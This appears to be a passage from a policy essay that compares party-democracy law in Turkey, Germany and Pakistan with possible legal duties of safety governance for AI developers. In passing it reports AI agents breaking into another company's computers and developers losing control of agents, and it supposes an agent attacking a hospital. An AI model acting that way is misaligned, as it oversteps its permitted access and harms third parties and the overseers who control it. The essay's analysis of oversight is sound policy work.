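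It then affected the appeal. Özel had appealed in the party's name to the Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest civil court, and bianet's *CHP "mutlak butlan" kararı Yargıtay'da* (2026) reported in July that the file had arrived. He later left the CHP and founded a new party. In September the leaders whom the lower court had reinstated withdrew the CHP's appeal, saying they wanted to hold a new congress without delay. Özel's party answered that those leaders feared losing. Ekonomim's *CHP'nin temyizden feragat kararı* describes the dispute over whether the Court of Cassation must rule anyway.

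Newspaper reports conflicted on whether any appeal was left. Hürriyet's *CHP butlanda temyizden feragat etti* reported that an appeal by Savaş was still pending, but the CHP's spokesman said in Türkiye Gazetesi's *CHP’de kongre ve kurultay için kritik eşik aşıldı* that the other appellants had withdrawn too. By late November the Court of Cassation did not appear to have ruled.

A criminal court had meanwhile convicted nine people of interfering with the vote, including Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's jailed mayor, who had chaired the congress. On 18 November 2026 it sentenced each to two years and one month in prison and acquitted three others. Bans on political activity will follow only if the convictions become final, according to NTV's *CHP kurultay davasında karar çıktı* (2026). The indictment alleged that delegates had to photograph their ballots to prove how they had voted, which would defeat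 the purpose of a secret ballot.

İmamoğlu's lawyer objected that each of the two cases was used to justify the other, according to bianet's *CHP 38. Kurultay Davası*. He has a point, because the appeals court had drawn partly on material from the criminal investigation, and the prosecutors then relied on the appeals court's ruling.

### Why Germany did better

German law has let party members defeat their leaders. Bernd Lucke helped found the Alternative for Germany in 2013 and lost its leadership in a vote at a party congress two years later. In 2019 the Social Democrats' members chose two little-known politicians over Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister. The law requires the regular secret votes that make a challenge possible, though it did not require the 2019 ballot of all the members.

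Several conditions probably helped. Germany's courts are independent of the governing parties, as suggested by the Hamburg ruling, which hurt the party in power. The law's detailed rules leave judges less room to favour anyone. Officials can also refuse a defective list of candidates, which gives parties a reason to follow the rules.

The law may not have caused Germany's success. Norway's parties scored well without such a law, and German parties might have become democratic after 1945 anyway. Leaders can also find ways around the rules. The party that Sahra Wagenknecht founded in 2024 used its right to turn applicants away and had only about 1,100 members at the start of 2025. A small membership that the founders have vetted is unlikely to vote them out.

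### From parties to AI developers

None of these studies of parties considers companies. The following argument applies their findings to AI developers by inference, and no study has tested it:

1. The people who run an organisation control most of the facts about how it makes decisions.
2. Outsiders can check that a body exists or that a vote took place much more easily than they can check whether anyone had a real choice.
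3. So leaders who dislike a duty can satisfy its form and carry on as before.
4. An enforcer with enough power to look behind the form may use that power for purposes of its own.
5. So a legal duty of internal governance will often change little, and giving the enforcer more discretion will make abuse more likely.

The premise about who controls the facts is even more plausible for AI developers than for parties. Hundreds of delegates attend a party congress, and many will talk to journalists. A developer's safety meetings involve a few people who may have signed confidentiality agreements.

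But a safety failure can leave evidence that the developer doesn't control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were acting on another company's computers. A rigged leadership vote, by contrast, harms people inside the party and may leave no trace outside it. Still, outsiders can't see failures that stay inside the company. California learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents only because OpenAI reported it.

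### Can anyone tell a good committee from a bad one?

The difference between form and conduct carries over to safety committees almost completely. Suppose a state requires Northlight, the invented developer, to put every release before a committee of directors, and a careful committee would block one release in ten. Over a year, the committee approves all 12 releases. A careful committee would produce that record about 28 percent of the time, so the regulator can't conclude much from it. The figure would fall below 5 percent only after 29 approvals in a row, and by then a dangerous model might already have been released.

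Blocked releases would be better evidence, but they would not be conclusive. A committee could object to a few unimportant products to look independent, and management did not resist the delays that OpenAI's committee requested.

Regulators can test some of a company's conduct directly, which they cannot do with a party. For example, they can hire experts to try to get an AI agent out of Northlight's test network, but nobody can rerun the CHP's congress without the alleged gifts to see who would have won. Independent measurements of chimney emissions made Gujarat's pollution auditors much more honest, and regulators could check a test network in a similar way.

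A safety committee is also only a means of making a company safer. Supporters of internal party democracy value fair votes for their own sake, so a party that fairly chooses a bad leader has still complied with the law. But a company that lets an AI agent attack a hospital has failed, even if its safety committee is exemplary. A legislature can therefore punish the company for the attack and worry less about the committee, at least where the harm would fall short of a catastrophe.

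### Would leaders just go through the motions?

Whether leaders meet a law's formal requirements without serving its purpose depends on what they want and who can stop them. Among parties, Nigeria's senators found a way around a primary, while many European parties gave their members more protection in disputes than the law required. Some AI developers might likewise do more than a statute requires, especially if they already want a strong committee but worry about falling behind their rivals.

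Parties have an advantage over companies because they have insiders with a reason to complain. Machina, the PTI complainants, Savaş and the Hamburg rebels were all insiders, or said they were, and believed their own party had wronged them. A safety committee has no comparable group to hold it to its rules. Most of the people a dangerous model would hurt are outsiders who don't know what the committee decided and usually can't sue over it. Shareholders can sue, but a delayed release may cost them money. Employees have the knowledge and sometimes a motive to sue, but their right to report dangers doesn't let them enforce the committee's decisions in court.

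A company law modelled on party law would therefore probably work worse than the original unless the legislature gave someone the right to enforce it. The legislature could let any member of the safety committee ask a court to stop a release that management had approved over the committee's veto. Members would need protection from dismissal to use that right. Even then, it would help only if at least one of them was willing to take the company to court.

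### Does the enforcer have interests of its own?

The Pakistani and Turkish cases apply least directly to companies. A politician who cripples a rival party may gain its seats, but an attorney general who halts a model test gains nothing as valuable. A legislature also has fewer conflicts of interest when it regulates companies than when it regulates parties. Pizzimenti and colleagues stress that parties are unusual because they write the rules for their own field. AI developers lobby for weak rules but can't vote on them.

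Governments still have interests in AI companies. They buy the companies' products, and they may want a domestic developer to beat a foreign one. An official running for re-election might want to sue an unpopular company, and a president could be harsher with a developer whose owner supports his opponents. The federal government in the United States has asked for promises that nobody can enforce, so for now it seems more likely to be too lenient than too harsh, though that could change quickly after a disaster.

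Whoever is in power, a duty to have "adequate" safety governance would give officials the discretion to treat one developer as Pakistan's commission treated PTI and another as it treated the Awami National Party. Rules that set fixed terms for committee members, say who may dismiss them and impose deadlines for reporting incidents would be harder to apply selectively, but easier to satisfy on paper. Legislators can't avoid this trade-off entirely. German party law manages it fairly well by being precise about the protections that challengers need and leaving much of the rest to the parties.

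### Legal rights and remedies

The constitutional limits on American party laws mostly do not carry over to companies. Courts struck down California's rules on party chairs for violating freedom of association, which protects the opposition from politicians in power. An AI developer, which exists only by statute, has a much weaker claim to that freedom when it decides who approves its products. Its better defences are the internal affairs doctrine and the limits on compelled speech.

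Courts can also act faster against a company, because a mistake does less harm. If a judge wrongly delays Northlight's new model by a month, Northlight loses sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. Wrongly taking away a party's symbol 26 days before an election puts millions of voters at a disadvantage, and that can't be undone after the vote. So a court could reasonably halt a dangerous test on evidence too thin to disqualify a party.

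The CHP case suggests that such an emergency order should not replace an organization's leaders. The appeals court replaced the party's leaders before its ruling was final, which let the new leaders withdraw the party's appeal. A judge who replaced an AI developer's directors during a lawsuit would create the same problem. An order to stop the test would leave the directors in place to argue that the judge was wrong.
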